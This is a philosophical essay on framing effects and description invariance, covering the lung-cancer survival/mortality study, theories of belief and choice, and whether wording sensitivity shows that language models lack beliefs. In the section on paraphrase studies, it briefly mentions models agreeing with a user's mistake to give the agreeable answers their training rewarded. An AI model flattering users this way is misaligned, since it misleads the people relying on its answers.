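The theory is stricter than its conclusion suggests. It separates "The soup is hot" from "The soup is hot, and it either contains cysteine or doesn't", because the longer sentence may bring in something outside the agent's problem. But whether a compound sentence helps to solve a problem depends only on the simple sentences in it, so the theory always treats two logically equivalent sentences alike if they are built from the same simple sentences. If someone could arrange the weather and intended that it be windy and rainy, she would also intend that it be rainy and windy. To get the right result for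 the patient, the theory has to treat his two descriptions as separate simple sentences and ignore the fact that losing one's teeth is not saving them.

### Testing the agreement about obvious equivalents

The three accounts of credence give different answers for most kinds of equivalence.

| Kind of equivalence | Smithies | Pettigrew | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reference, discoverable only by investigation | Credences may differ, even ideally | They may differ until evidence rules out the mixed cases | Doesn't apply unless the identity is provable |
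| Mathematical | Probably the same as for logic | They may differ until the reasoning is worth its cost | They may differ on any day but not in the limit, if the equivalence is provable |
| Logical, but takes work to see | Equal by ideal standards, but may differ by ordinary ones | They may differ until the reasoning is worth its cost | They may differ on any day but not in the limit |
| Logical, with a concept the person lacks | No requirement | No requirement, since she has no credence in one of them | Doesn't arise, since the language is fixed |
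| Obvious | Equal by both standards | Equal, because the reasoning costs almost nothing | They may differ on any day but not in the limit |

The logical induction criterion permits a reasoner, for a while, to have a credence of 0.8 in "It is windy and rainy" and 0.1 in "It is rainy and windy". These sentences are obviously equivalent, and nobody would defend a person with those credences. To forbid them, we would have to add a rule about what a reasoner must get right on a given day.

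Pettigrew's account forbids such a difference only when the expected benefit of removing it outweighs the effort. If the credences are 0.70 and 0.69, making them equal may not be worth a second's thought. That is sensible, but small differences can add up along the series of obvious steps that connects the sentences about Ann and Cy. If there were ten steps and each allowed a difference of 0.02, the first and last credences could be 0.2 apart. If every obvious step requires exact equality, anyone who has credences in all the sentences in the series must have the same credence in the first and the last, whether or not she has noticed the connection. So we can't demand exact equality for all obvious pairs and also let difficult pairs differ, unless the demand applies only to pairs that the person is comparing.

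With that restriction, the requirement is hard to reject. A person who has both sentences in mind, understands them and sees that they are equivalent can't reasonably keep giving them different credences. This holds whether or not the equivalence was obvious. Someone who has worked through the sentences about Ann and Cy is under the same requirement as someone who has glanced at "windy and rainy" and "rainy and windy". Obviousness affects only how soon the requirement applies and how hard it is to excuse a person who hasn't yet seen the equivalence.

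## Whether framing effects are a case of opacity

Someone who sees that two descriptions are equivalent can't reasonably keep different credences in them. People choosing between medical treatments often seem to do something similar. They favour an operation when told that ninety patients in a hundred survive it, but turn against it when told that ten in a hundred die. Psychologists call it a framing effect when replacing one description with an equivalent one changes people's judgements or choices. A report of what these people favour seems to resist substitution, just as a report of Anna's beliefs does. The question is whether they have an excuse like hers.

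### Description invariance

Description invariance is the principle that attitudes and choices should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions a person receives. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), rank it among the main assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. By 1986, many theorists had given up the assumption that we may ignore circumstances in which our options have the same outcome, and some had given up transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but nobody had proposed giving up invariance. Most theorists build invariance into the way they describe options rather than stating it, much as the orthodox theory of credence builds in one number for each proposition.

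Tversky and Kahneman first put the principle broadly: different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. Suppose Anna can invite one guest to a literary dinner, and she prefers Orwell to a local poet and the poet to Blair. She violates the broad principle, because Orwell and Blair are the same man and her preference depends on how he is described. Tversky and Kahneman then give a more careful version, about descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, recognise as describing the same problem. Reflection alone wouldn't show Anna that Orwell is Blair, so this version doesn't apply to her. It does apply to anyone who could recognise the equivalence on reflection but hasn't reflected, because Tversky and Kahneman add that the choice should be the same "even without the benefit of such reflection".

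They note that the economist Kenneth Arrow called the principle extensionality, and they cite *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, the published version of Arrow (1981). The word has a different use here than in logic, since nobody thinks preferences should depend only on truth value.

### The lung-cancer study

The best-known medical example comes from McNeil and colleagues, in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. They told only some respondents which treatment was which, and gave some the probabilities of living and others the probabilities of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive, relative to radiation, when the figures were probabilities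 of living.

Tversky and Kahneman reprint the two versions. Each gives the outcomes for 100 people who have each treatment.

| | Alive, surgery | Alive, radiation | Dead, surgery | Dead, radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

One group saw only the two columns on the left, in words, and the other saw only the two on the right. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the first group and 44% of the second preferred radiation. They call these overall percentages, so the figures seem to combine patients, students and physicians. But the first group had fewer than 250 members and the second had 336, together only about half of the 1,153 people who took part. Both versions name the treatments, so the figures presumably leave out the people who chose between unnamed ones.

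The two percentages come from different people, so the study doesn't show that any individual contradicted himself. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least a quarter of the respondents would have chosen radiation after reading about deaths and surgery after reading about survivors. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among patients.

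They explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less than the one before. A simple calculation shows how this can reverse a choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a number of survivors and the badness of a number of deaths are each the square root of that number.

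- **Survivors.** Surgery scores √90 + √68 + √34 = 23.6, and radiation scores √100 + √77 + √22 = 23.5. Surgery is slightly better.
- **Deaths.** Surgery scores √10 + √32 + √66 = 16.9, and radiation scores √0 + √23 + √78 = 13.6. This time a high score is bad, so radiation is much better.

The ten deaths during or soon after surgery account for most of the difference. Square roots change fastest near zero, so going from no deaths to ten matters much more in the calculation than going from 100 survivors to 90. If we used the plain numbers instead, surgery would be behind by seven in both calculations. So the wording can affect the choice only because people don't value lives in proportion to their number and don't convert one set of figures into the other before choosing.

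Tversky and Kahneman find the second failure surprising, since we do this kind of conversion all the time in other tasks. A white plate looks white and round even when we see it at an angle in poor light. Listeners remember what a speaker said but soon forget whether he used the active or the passive voice. Apparently we don't do anything similar automatically when we compare treatments.

### Does opacity excuse the respondents?

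We could call "favours surgery, given that …" an opaque context, so that a report using the survival figures may be true and one using the mortality figures false. That seems right, but it only describes the framing effect. Reports about Kelly, who didn't connect the grizzly cub with the danger she was in, are also opaque, yet she reasoned badly. Anna was excused because she lacked a piece of information, so we need to know what the respondents lacked.

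Berto and Özgün (2023) address this question in *The Logic of Framing Effects* by ruling out the usual answers. In their example, a physician believes that certain patients should have surgery with a 90% one-month survival rate, but doesn't believe that they should have surgery with a 10% first-month mortality rate.

The physician doesn't seem to be missing a fact, as Anna was. Both medical figures have to be learned from evidence, and the evidence for one is evidence for the other. The inference isn't too hard for him either, as it would be if one of the sentences were long and tangled or the link between them needed a difficult proof. He only has to subtract 90 from 100. He also has the necessary concepts, since any test of competence would show that he understands both survival and mortality.

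Berto and Özgün also set aside the possibility that his attitude is one that can differ between equivalent descriptions even in a perfect reasoner, as some people think wanting can. They are concerned with belief, where this possibility is much less plausible.

So the respondents have less of an excuse than Anna, the student with the truth table or the logician who had never heard of cysteine, each of whom could point to something she lacked. Pettigrew's standard is that we should reason whenever the benefit outweighs the effort, and a subtraction that might change a decision about cancer meets it.

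### Beliefs that are not in use

Berto and Özgün think the physician knows everything he needs to but isn't using all of it. Working memory, which holds what we are thinking about at the moment, has very little room compared with long-term memory. Berto and Özgün call a belief active if it is available in working memory and passive if it is stored in long-term memory. When the physician reads about survival, he may not think about mortality, although he knows how the two are related.

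Their model represents long-term memory as a finite collection of memory cells. Each cell is a pair (*O*, *a*), where *O* is the set of possible worlds that the stored information leaves open and *a* is a topic. At any moment one cell is active. Here |φ| is the set of worlds where φ is true, t(φ) is the topic of φ, *I* is the set of worlds that every cell leaves open, and *b* is the fusion of the topics of all the cells.

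- The agent actively believes φ if and only if φ is true throughout *O* and t(φ) is part of *a*, where (*O*, *a*) is the active cell.
- The agent passively believes φ if and only if φ is true throughout *I* and t(φ) is part of *b*.

The rules about topics are the same as in Berto's logic of belief, so reordering a conjunction still doesn't change whether the agent believes it.

To apply the model to the physician, let S be "Patients should have this operation, which 90 in 100 survive" and M be "Patients should have this operation, from which 10 in 100 die". Two worlds are enough. In *w*₁ patients should have the operation, and in *w*₂ they shouldn't. S and M are both true in *w*₁ and both false in *w*₂. The topic of S is survival, and the topic of M is mortality. The physician has two memory cells, ({*w*₁}, survival) and ({*w*₁, *w*₂}, mortality).

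| | S | M |
|---|---|---|
| Survival cell active | Believed | Not believed, because the topic is missing |
| Mortality cell active | Not believed, because topic and information are both missing | Not believed, because the information is missing |
| Passive belief | Believed | Believed |

He also passively believes that S is true if and only if M is. This equivalence is true in both worlds, and its topic is the fusion of survival and mortality. The two cells together cover that topic, but neither covers it alone, so he never actively believes the equivalence. Berto and Özgün prove that their logic allows someone to actively believe one sentence and passively believe that it is equivalent to another, without actively believing the other.

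The table shows that topics explain less than one might expect. The surprising case is the physician who reads about deaths and doesn't believe M. He is already thinking about mortality, so a missing topic can't be the reason. His mortality cell must contain less information, as in Stalnaker's account of fragmented belief.

The problem is worse if he turns against the operation when he reads about deaths. His second cell is then ({*w*₂}, mortality), and no world belongs to both cells. *I* is therefore empty, and he passively believes everything that can be said about survival and mortality, including that nobody ever survives an operation. Berto and Özgün want to allow inconsistent beliefs in long-term memory, where they do no harm as long as we don't think of them together. But they define passive belief by pooling all the cells, which causes this problem, and Lewis kept his fragments apart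 to avoid it.

It is also unclear whether survival and mortality are different topics. If dying is just not surviving, Berto's rule that "not" adds no topic suggests that both sets of figures are about the same thing. The account of topics as questions gives the same result. "How many of the hundred survived?" and "How many of the hundred died?" divide the possible worlds in the same way, since 90 survivors means 10 deaths. Berto and Özgün don't commit to any account of what topics are, so they can say that the two differ. Their reason is that hearing about mortality makes people think about it, while hearing about survival may not. That is plausible, but it makes a sentence's topic whatever the sentence brings to mind, which could differ from person to person.

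Berto and Özgün acknowledge that their model explains only some framing effects. A shopper who buys the first satisfactory item in a list would have bought something else if the list had been in another order. The model ignores order, so it can't represent her. It also doesn't contain any values, so unlike prospect theory, it can't explain why thinking about death should make people favour radiation.

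Berto and Özgün want a logic that fits real people better than economists' model of perfectly consistent agents does. Their account doesn't defend the physician, and they don't claim it does. Limited memory explains why the man in the thunderstorm tried to use his computer during a power cut, but he was still right to feel foolish. The physician has less excuse, because the figures were on the page in front of him and he only had to remember what "survive" means.

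### What a choice of words tells the hearer

One way to defend the respondents is to deny that the two descriptions gave them the same information. Fisher (2020) argues in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension* that audiences may be responding to real differences in meaning where psychologists have seen errors of reasoning.

Her main example is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everybody, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that everybody would. The certain option was preferred by 72% of the first group and 22% of the second. The usual view is that the certain options are the same, but "200 people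 will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so we can hear it as "at least 200 will be saved", and we can hear "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". On those readings, the certain option is better in the first version.

The lung-cancer figures are harder to reinterpret in this way because they give outcomes per hundred patients. Someone who reads "of 100 people, 90 live" can have little doubt that the other ten die.

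Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that logically equivalent descriptions can still give a hearer different information, because a speaker has to choose between them. When a glass has water up to the middle, someone who has just watched another person drink from it is more likely to call it half empty than someone who has watched it being filled. So a hearer who can't see the glass can reasonably guess its history from the words. She has learned something from the speaker's choice of sentence, and isn't treating equivalent contents differently.

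The same could be true of a surgeon. Suppose she quotes survival figures 80% of the time when she thinks a patient should have the operation and 40% of the time when she doesn't, and otherwise quotes mortality figures. A patient who begins with a credence of 0.5 that she favours the operation should update like this:

- After hearing survival figures: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67
- After hearing mortality figures: (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25

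These numbers are invented, but any patient who trusts her surgeon and thinks the wording reflects the surgeon's opinion should move in the same direction. The equivalence of the statistics does not make her irrational.

This defence seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. In McNeil's study the researchers, not a surgeon, decided which figures each group would see, so the wording carried no information about the treatments. Respondents who didn't know this may have read the questionnaire as they would read ordinary advice, which is a reasonable habit. But we would then expect physicians to rely less on such hints, since they know more about cancer treatment, yet the effect was no smaller among them.

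### Macbeth's two descriptions

Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, claims that a person can be perfectly rational in preferring an act to some alternative under one description and preferring the alternative under another, even while knowing that both descriptions pick out the same act. His central example is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who owes loyalty to the king and wants his crown.

1. Macbeth prefers doing his feudal duty to murdering the king.
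2. He prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his feudal duty.
3. He knows that bravely taking the throne just is murdering the king.

Macbeth prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, but he prefers doing his duty to murdering the king. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. If we could replace "bravely taking the throne" with "murdering the king", Macbeth would prefer the murder to his duty and his duty to the murder. Bermúdez argues that quasi-cyclical preferences can be correct because each description draws attention to a genuine reason. "Murdering the king" draws attention to Macbeth's obligations, and "bravely taking the throne" to his ambition. On this view, frames are part of how we reason about complicated choices.

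Bermúdez also gives less violent examples. People can resist a temptation by deliberately describing it less attractively. Players in a game may cooperate if they frame it as a problem for both of them. And people in a long dispute may have to learn to see it as their opponents do, which means holding incompatible descriptions in mind at the same time.

One can accept that frames bring out reasons and still object that reasons for and against an act don't have to produce two preferences. A buyer can like a house for its garden and dislike it for its damp, and then decide whether she wants it. Macbeth also has to decide, since he can't kill the king under one description and spare him under the other. Once he has considered both reasons, neither description gives him anything further to weigh. If he still has both preferences, a crooked adviser can charge him a small fee to switch from sparing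 the king to killing him for the throne, remind him that this is murder, and charge him again to switch back. Economists call this a money pump.

Bermúdez could reply that Macbeth's two reasons can't be weighed on a single scale. But then it would be more accurate to say that Macbeth has no settled preference between duty and murder than to say that he has two. The temptation example fits this objection quite well, since a smoker who reframes the next cigarette wants to end up with one preference that she can accept.

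The argument is also difficult to extend to the cancer patients. Fisher distinguishes frames that are logically equivalent from frames that emphasise different considerations, such as treating climate change as a matter of the environment or of social justice. Macbeth's descriptions are much closer to the second kind. A person can take a throne bravely without murdering anyone, although the two coincide in Macbeth's case. Each description therefore mentions something the other leaves out. It is hard to find anything left out of the cancer figures. If 90 of 100 patients survive, ten die, so the survival figures already include whatever reason those deaths give against surgery. Bermúdez may be right about Macbeth, but that would not give the respondents a defence.

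### Making descriptions the objects of choice

If people choose differently when the description changes, perhaps a theory of choice should begin with descriptions, as *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) does. The usual theory assumes a set of possible states of the world and treats an option as a function that gives an outcome for each state. Blume, Easley and Halpern point out that people making real choices aren't given a list of states. In their theory, an option is a short program such as "If the broker recommends IBM, then buy IBM, else buy Google". The part after "if" is a test, a sentence in a language that the decision maker uses to describe the world.

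In the cancer example, "90 of 100 surgical patients live through the post-operative period" and "10 of 100 surgical patients die in that period" are separate tests, and nothing in the formal language connects them. The connection comes from what Blume and colleagues call the agent's theory, the set of tests she takes to be true in every state. A sophisticated agent's theory will contain, for every number *k* from 1 to 100, the axiom that *k* people live if and only if 100 − *k* die.

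A reduced version shows what the axiom does. Let L be the test about living and D the test about dying, and compare these two programs, where *c* is any fixed choice:

- If L, then have surgery, else *c*.
- If D, then have surgery, else *c*.

An agent without the axiom recognises four cases: L and D are both true, only L is, only D is, or neither is. The programs lead to different choices in the two middle cases, so she can prefer one program to the other. An agent who accepts "L if and only if D" rules out the middle cases. In the two cases that remain, the programs lead to the same choice.

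Blume and colleagues prove that the agent must then be indifferent between the two programs. Their proof uses a cancellation axiom, which says roughly that if two lists of programs are equivalent in every case the agent recognises, she can't prefer every program on one list to its counterpart on the other. When each list has one program, she must therefore consider each at least as good as the other. The same holds for descriptions. If the survival and mortality figures are equivalent under her theory, she can't prefer surgery on condition that the survival figures are correct but radiation on condition that the mortality figures are.

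So whether an agent recognises an equivalence becomes a fact about her, like a belief or a taste. Blume and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it attributes the framing effect to respondents' failure to recognise that the two tests are equivalent. List and Pettigrew similarly let Anna's worlds depend on what she could rule out. In the basic version of Blume and colleagues' theory, though, the agent recognises all logical equivalences, so she must be indifferent between a program that tests L and one that tests "not not L". To describe someone who misses this equivalence, they add what are in effect impossible worlds, states in which a sentence and its negation can both be true or both be false.

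The theory is too simple to describe the physicians. Experienced doctors would agree at once, if asked, that 90 in 100 live if and only if 10 in 100 die, so it would be strange to say that they don't accept it. Berto and Özgün's distinction between active and passive belief lets us say that the doctors accept the axiom but don't apply it. The theory also has the same weakness as List's when it is used as a standard for criticising people, because we could make any pattern of choices consistent by leaving out enough axioms. Tversky and Kahneman's careful version of invariance avoids this because it relies on the axioms the person would accept on reflection, whether or not she has reflected.

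### Pointing out the equivalence

We can separate these views by asking what should happen when somebody tells the respondent that the two descriptions are equivalent. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the difference should disappear and should never have been there. For Blume and colleagues, it has to disappear once the agent adds the axiom to her theory. Berto and Özgün's logic has the same consequence for belief. If one active cell covers both topics and its information is enough for S, the agent actively believes M as well.

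On Sher and McKenzie's account, people may still have a reason to respond differently to two descriptions after learning that they are equivalent. A patient who knows that 90 survivors means 10 deaths can still wonder why her surgeon mentioned the deaths. She loses this reason if she learns that a coin toss determined the wording. Only Bermúdez allows the responses to differ when the agent knows the descriptions are equivalent and the choice of words carries no information.

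Some evidence suggests that people would revise their choices. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people preferred A to B and D to C, and 73% chose both A and D. Added together, A and D give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while B and C give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. B and C are plainly better, and everyone chose that combination when the options were presented in this combined form. People who had chosen A and D were very surprised to learn that they had picked the worse combination. They didn't defend their choices by saying that the separate descriptions had brought out different reasons.

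Seeing that equivalence takes some arithmetic, so this case is a weaker test than the cancer figures. With the disease problem, where the arithmetic is trivial, the effect has persisted even when the same people answered both versions. But people can answer both versions without noticing that they are equivalent.

Studies that give people both sets of figures come closer to the test. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw survival figures, with or without mortality figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only mortality figures. The systematic review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* lists a study with a similar pattern, in which people who read only a negative description found a harsher but more effective treatment less desirable than people who read a positive or mixed one. This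 suggests many people who have read only about deaths would change their minds if they also read about survivors. It doesn't show that surgery is the right choice, because invariance requires only that a patient choose the same treatment under both descriptions. She still has to decide how much risk of dying in the next few weeks to accept for a better chance of being alive in five years.

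## The argument that wording sensitivity rules out belief in language models

Physicians judged surgery differently depending on whether they read about survivors or deaths, and nobody concluded that they had no beliefs about surgery. People do draw that conclusion about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict how a text will continue. If you reword a question to a model without meaning to change what you are asking, its answer sometimes changes. This wording sensitivity is the basis of a short argument:

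1. Anyone who believes *p* responds alike to every wording of *p*.
2. This model does not respond alike to every wording of *p*.
3. Therefore, this model does not believe *p*.

The argument is valid, but it applies to only one content at a time. To show that a model has no beliefs at all, premise 2 would have to be true of everything the model might believe. A model whose answers about the atomic number of cobalt change with the wording may still answer that Paris is the capital of France however the question is worded.

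### Who argues this way

Few authors state the argument this bluntly. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, quotes a blog post that gives several reasons for denying that chatbots have beliefs, including that "they change their answers" and lack a stable "opinion". The post was written in the GPT-4 era, and its author expected to be able to speak of beliefs once models became more stable, even if not perfectly so. Downes replies by asking how we know that students have beliefs.

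*Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), a study based on interviews with philosophers, reports a similar complaint. Some of them were wary of using language models because trivial changes to a prompt seemed to change the response. That is a reason not to rely on a model, which is different from a reason to deny that it has beliefs. The study also notes that wording changes that look trivial to a layperson may matter to a philosopher because they alter the meaning, so some of the changes behind this complaint may have been important ones.

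*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) cites researchers who argue that models lack internal coherence because different framings of a problem can lead them to contradictory actions. This claim is weaker than the claim that models have no beliefs, since incoherent people still have beliefs. But the two claims are connected on an interpretationist view. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. If a system is too incoherent, that supposition no longer yields good predictions.

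Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the most careful version of the argument in *Deflating Deflationism*, where they call it the robustness strategy and criticise it. In their example, a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, so the tutor begins to suspect that she has memorised his questions. Likewise, if a model has some capacity, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails at one, we should lower our credence that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes.

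In this version, a changed answer is evidence against belief but doesn't rule it out. The strength of the evidence depends on how often real believers would also change their answers. Suppose we start with a credence of 0.5 that a model believes *p*, and that a system with no belief about *p* would change its answer half the time.

- If believers would change their answer to this rewording one time in ten, a change should lower our credence to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17.
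- If the rewording is so confusing that believers would change their answer four times in ten, our credence should fall only to (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.44.

The numbers are invented, but they show why we can't interpret a changed answer without knowing what kind of rewording caused it.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) offers the best modern defence of something like premise 1, although it doesn't use the premise to deny that models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would make a state inside a model count as a belief. A model turns each word or part of a word in a sentence into a long list of numbers, which it changes over many stages of calculation. Researchers can train a separate program, called a probe, to work out from these numbers whether the model treats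 the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. They look inside the model because they think its behaviour provides too little evidence. Bets can reveal a person's credences, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money.

They set four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate about matters where we would expect the model to be right, it should be coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers. Coherence includes rough consistency and, if beliefs come in degrees, rough agreement with the laws of probability. It also means that rewording a sentence while preserving its meaning "should not change the belief we extract".

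One of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons is theoretical. Decision theorists and formal epistemologists normally assign degrees of belief to a whole system of propositions, including combinations of them, and require the degrees to obey the laws of probability. If we want a model's beliefs to help explain its successes, they should at least come close to meeting these requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein add that, for the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, having any beliefs at all requires some coherence.

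They also argue that a good measuring technique should give the same result when we measure the same thing in slightly different ways. A probe should give the same reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as for "Proust was French and Paris is in France", and the same reading for "The cup is to the right of the dog" as for "The dog is to the left of the cup". If the readings differ, the probe is responding to superficial features of the sentence rather than to the belief.

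Finally, coherence lets us understand a model as viewing the world in roughly one way. If a probe gave very different readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", Herrmann and Levinstein say, we wouldn't know what the model really believed. The point is good, but the example shows how hard it is to write a fair test. The second sentence is weaker than the first, because it would also be true if the numbers were equal, and it is odd to say when you know they aren't. A person might hesitate over it because it is misleading, even if she had no doubt about the arithmetic.

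Herrmann and Levinstein say that coherence comes in degrees. People aren't perfectly coherent, but they are coherent enough for us to describe them usefully in terms of belief, and the more coherent a representation in a model is, other things being equal, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like. So under their requirement, one changed answer doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards to a range of models. They found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth but coherence was only moderate across models. They took their results to support the view that models can have propositional attitudes, at least on some standard philosophical accounts of belief.

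### Do believers respond alike to every wording?

Premise 1 is false as stated, because it implies that Pierre doesn't believe that London is pretty, and that nobody who needs pencil and paper to see that the sentences about Ann, Bob and Cy are equivalent believes either sentence.

The natural repair is to restrict the premise to obvious equivalents. Pierre and the person with the pencil are then no longer counterexamples, but the physicians still are, because they only had to do a subtraction. People also make such mistakes when no arithmetic is involved. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the Moses illusion, in which many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the man in the story was Noah. If you asked them whether Moses took animals on the Ark, many would say no. They answer the first question as if they believed something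 they would deny if asked directly.

At most, then, we can say that someone who believes *p* usually responds alike to obviously equivalent wordings of *p*. We still have to decide how much failure rules out belief. Grzankowski and colleagues think the extreme cases are easy. Hardly anyone would deny that a model has beliefs because of a single departure from human performance, and even people who readily ascribe beliefs to models should give weight to a catastrophic pattern of errors. The hard cases are models that make mistakes no human would make on some tasks but match or outperform people on others. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), an early paper that treats consistency under paraphrase as one test of a model's beliefs, warns that stricter definitions of belief exclude many beliefs that real people hold.

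Setting a minimum score would not solve the problem, because a model's score depends on which rewordings the researcher chooses. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for eight out of ten wordings of a question. If the researcher adds ten versions that differ only in punctuation and the model outputs "yes" for all of them, its score rises from 80% to 90%, even though the model has not changed.

It is better to ask whether ascribing the belief lets us predict more than we could without it, as we did with Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. Suppose both of the model's failures were on questions with a double negative. We can say that it believes *p* and is confused by double negatives, and we will probably predict its next twenty answers correctly. If the failures fell on different wordings each time we ran the test, we would predict less, but ascribing the belief would still predict the answers better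 than a coin toss. If "yes" and "no" were equally common and followed no pattern, a belief would explain nothing about the answers.

Passing the test proves little, because a program that prints "yes" whatever you type gives the same answer to every wording. Models have come close to this with a well-known riddle, in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, models kept giving this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was male. Here the models were not sensitive enough to wording. A believer's answers should stay the same when only the wording changes, but change when the content changes in a way that matters.

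### Does this model respond differently?

Premise 2 may hold for one model, topic and set of rewordings but not for another. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether four models gave in when a user challenged them, and found only moderate agreement between the results for a prompt and for two paraphrases of it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) posed dilemmas such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Its researchers used a paraphrase only if two judges agreed that it preserved the meaning and the task's constraints, read as natural English and made a real change to the wording. Across 262 pairs of prompts, they detected no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices. They add that this doesn't show that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

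The two results aren't directly comparable, because giving in to a user is different from choosing between a dog and a painting. A model that agrees with a user's mistake may have changed its belief, if it has beliefs, or it may be producing the agreeable answers that its training rewarded. People also say things they don't believe to end an argument. Premise 1 doesn't account for this possibility, since it moves directly from what someone believes to how she responds.

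The responses being compared may also come from different entities. Researchers often put each wording to a model in a fresh conversation, where an ordinary chatbot starts from the same state with no memory of the previous one. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware it runs on, and that this entity has what he calls quasi-beliefs. If he is right, conflicting answers from two conversations come from two entities, and neither has contradicted itself. Smolin and Wilder treat it as an open question whether beliefs belong to the model, to a single run of it or to a persona it adopts.

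This reply removes the contradiction but not the whole difficulty. The two entities started in exactly the same state and received nothing but their questions. Suppose one answers "yes" to a question about *p* and the other answers "no" to an obviously equivalent one. Unless the difference is due to chance in generating the answers, those answers depended on the wording and not only on their shared starting state. In that case, we have less reason to ascribe a belief about *p* to the model itself, even if each conversation contains one.

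### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) questions our assumption so far that an incoherent model is doing something wrong. It distinguishes the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her. No such standard applies to a toaster, so it is arational.

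They hold that belief differs from other mental states because its standard of correctness is truth. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective, but imagining it isn't defective just because it's false. They then apply this standard to a model that has only been through the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict how its training text continues. The states inside such a model are supposed to help it predict text, and a false representation that does this well is not defective. So even if these states represent the world, they aren't beliefs.

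Coherence norms don't apply to such a model either. Its training text comes from the internet and other sources that contradict one another, so a model that has learned the text properly should reproduce the contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues say people are different because we learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

Most people use models that have had further training. In one common method, human raters score a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to earn higher scores. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of the standard of correctness for states inside the model. Those states can then be beliefs, and coherence norms apply to them because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that raters can reward only what they themselves believe to be true.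 Raters may also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, they note, so it isn't clear which of the model's states come to have truth as part of their standard.

Even when rational norms apply to a model, its contradictory answers are hard to interpret. If it was trained both to learn an incoherent body of text and to be truthful, a contradiction could mean that it failed to be rational or that it learned its text well. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to control how incoherent the text was. In related work, Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could measure, and found that the model's internal probabilities appeared to track that incoherence. They see this as evidence that rational norms are largely effective in the model, but it might only show that the model learned its text well.

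If their account is right, wording sensitivity does little to show that language models lack beliefs. If a model's states don't have truth as their standard, they aren't beliefs, however steady its answers are. If they do have that standard, a change of answer when a question is reworded may show that the model is irrational, but not that it has no beliefs.

A follower of Davidson would object that we can't first identify a model's beliefs and then ask whether they are coherent, because states that don't fit together wouldn't be beliefs at all. This is the best way to defend a link between wording sensitivity and a lack of belief. But Davidson requires only that most of a believer's attitudes fit together, so it would take widespread incoherence to show that a model had no beliefs.

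### What could make the answer change

When a model's answer changes with the wording, the change may have any of several causes.

| Cause of the change | Example | What it would show about belief |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised co-reference | "Is Orwell a writer?" / "Is Blair a writer?" | The model has not connected the two names. It may still have beliefs about the man, as Anna does. |
| Unseen logical equivalence | The sentences about Ann, Bob and Cy | The model's reasoning is limited. It may still believe either sentence. |
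| Shift of subject matter | "Is the soup hot?" / "Is the soup hot, and does it either contain cysteine or not?" | Possibly nothing, since the two questions may concern different contents. |
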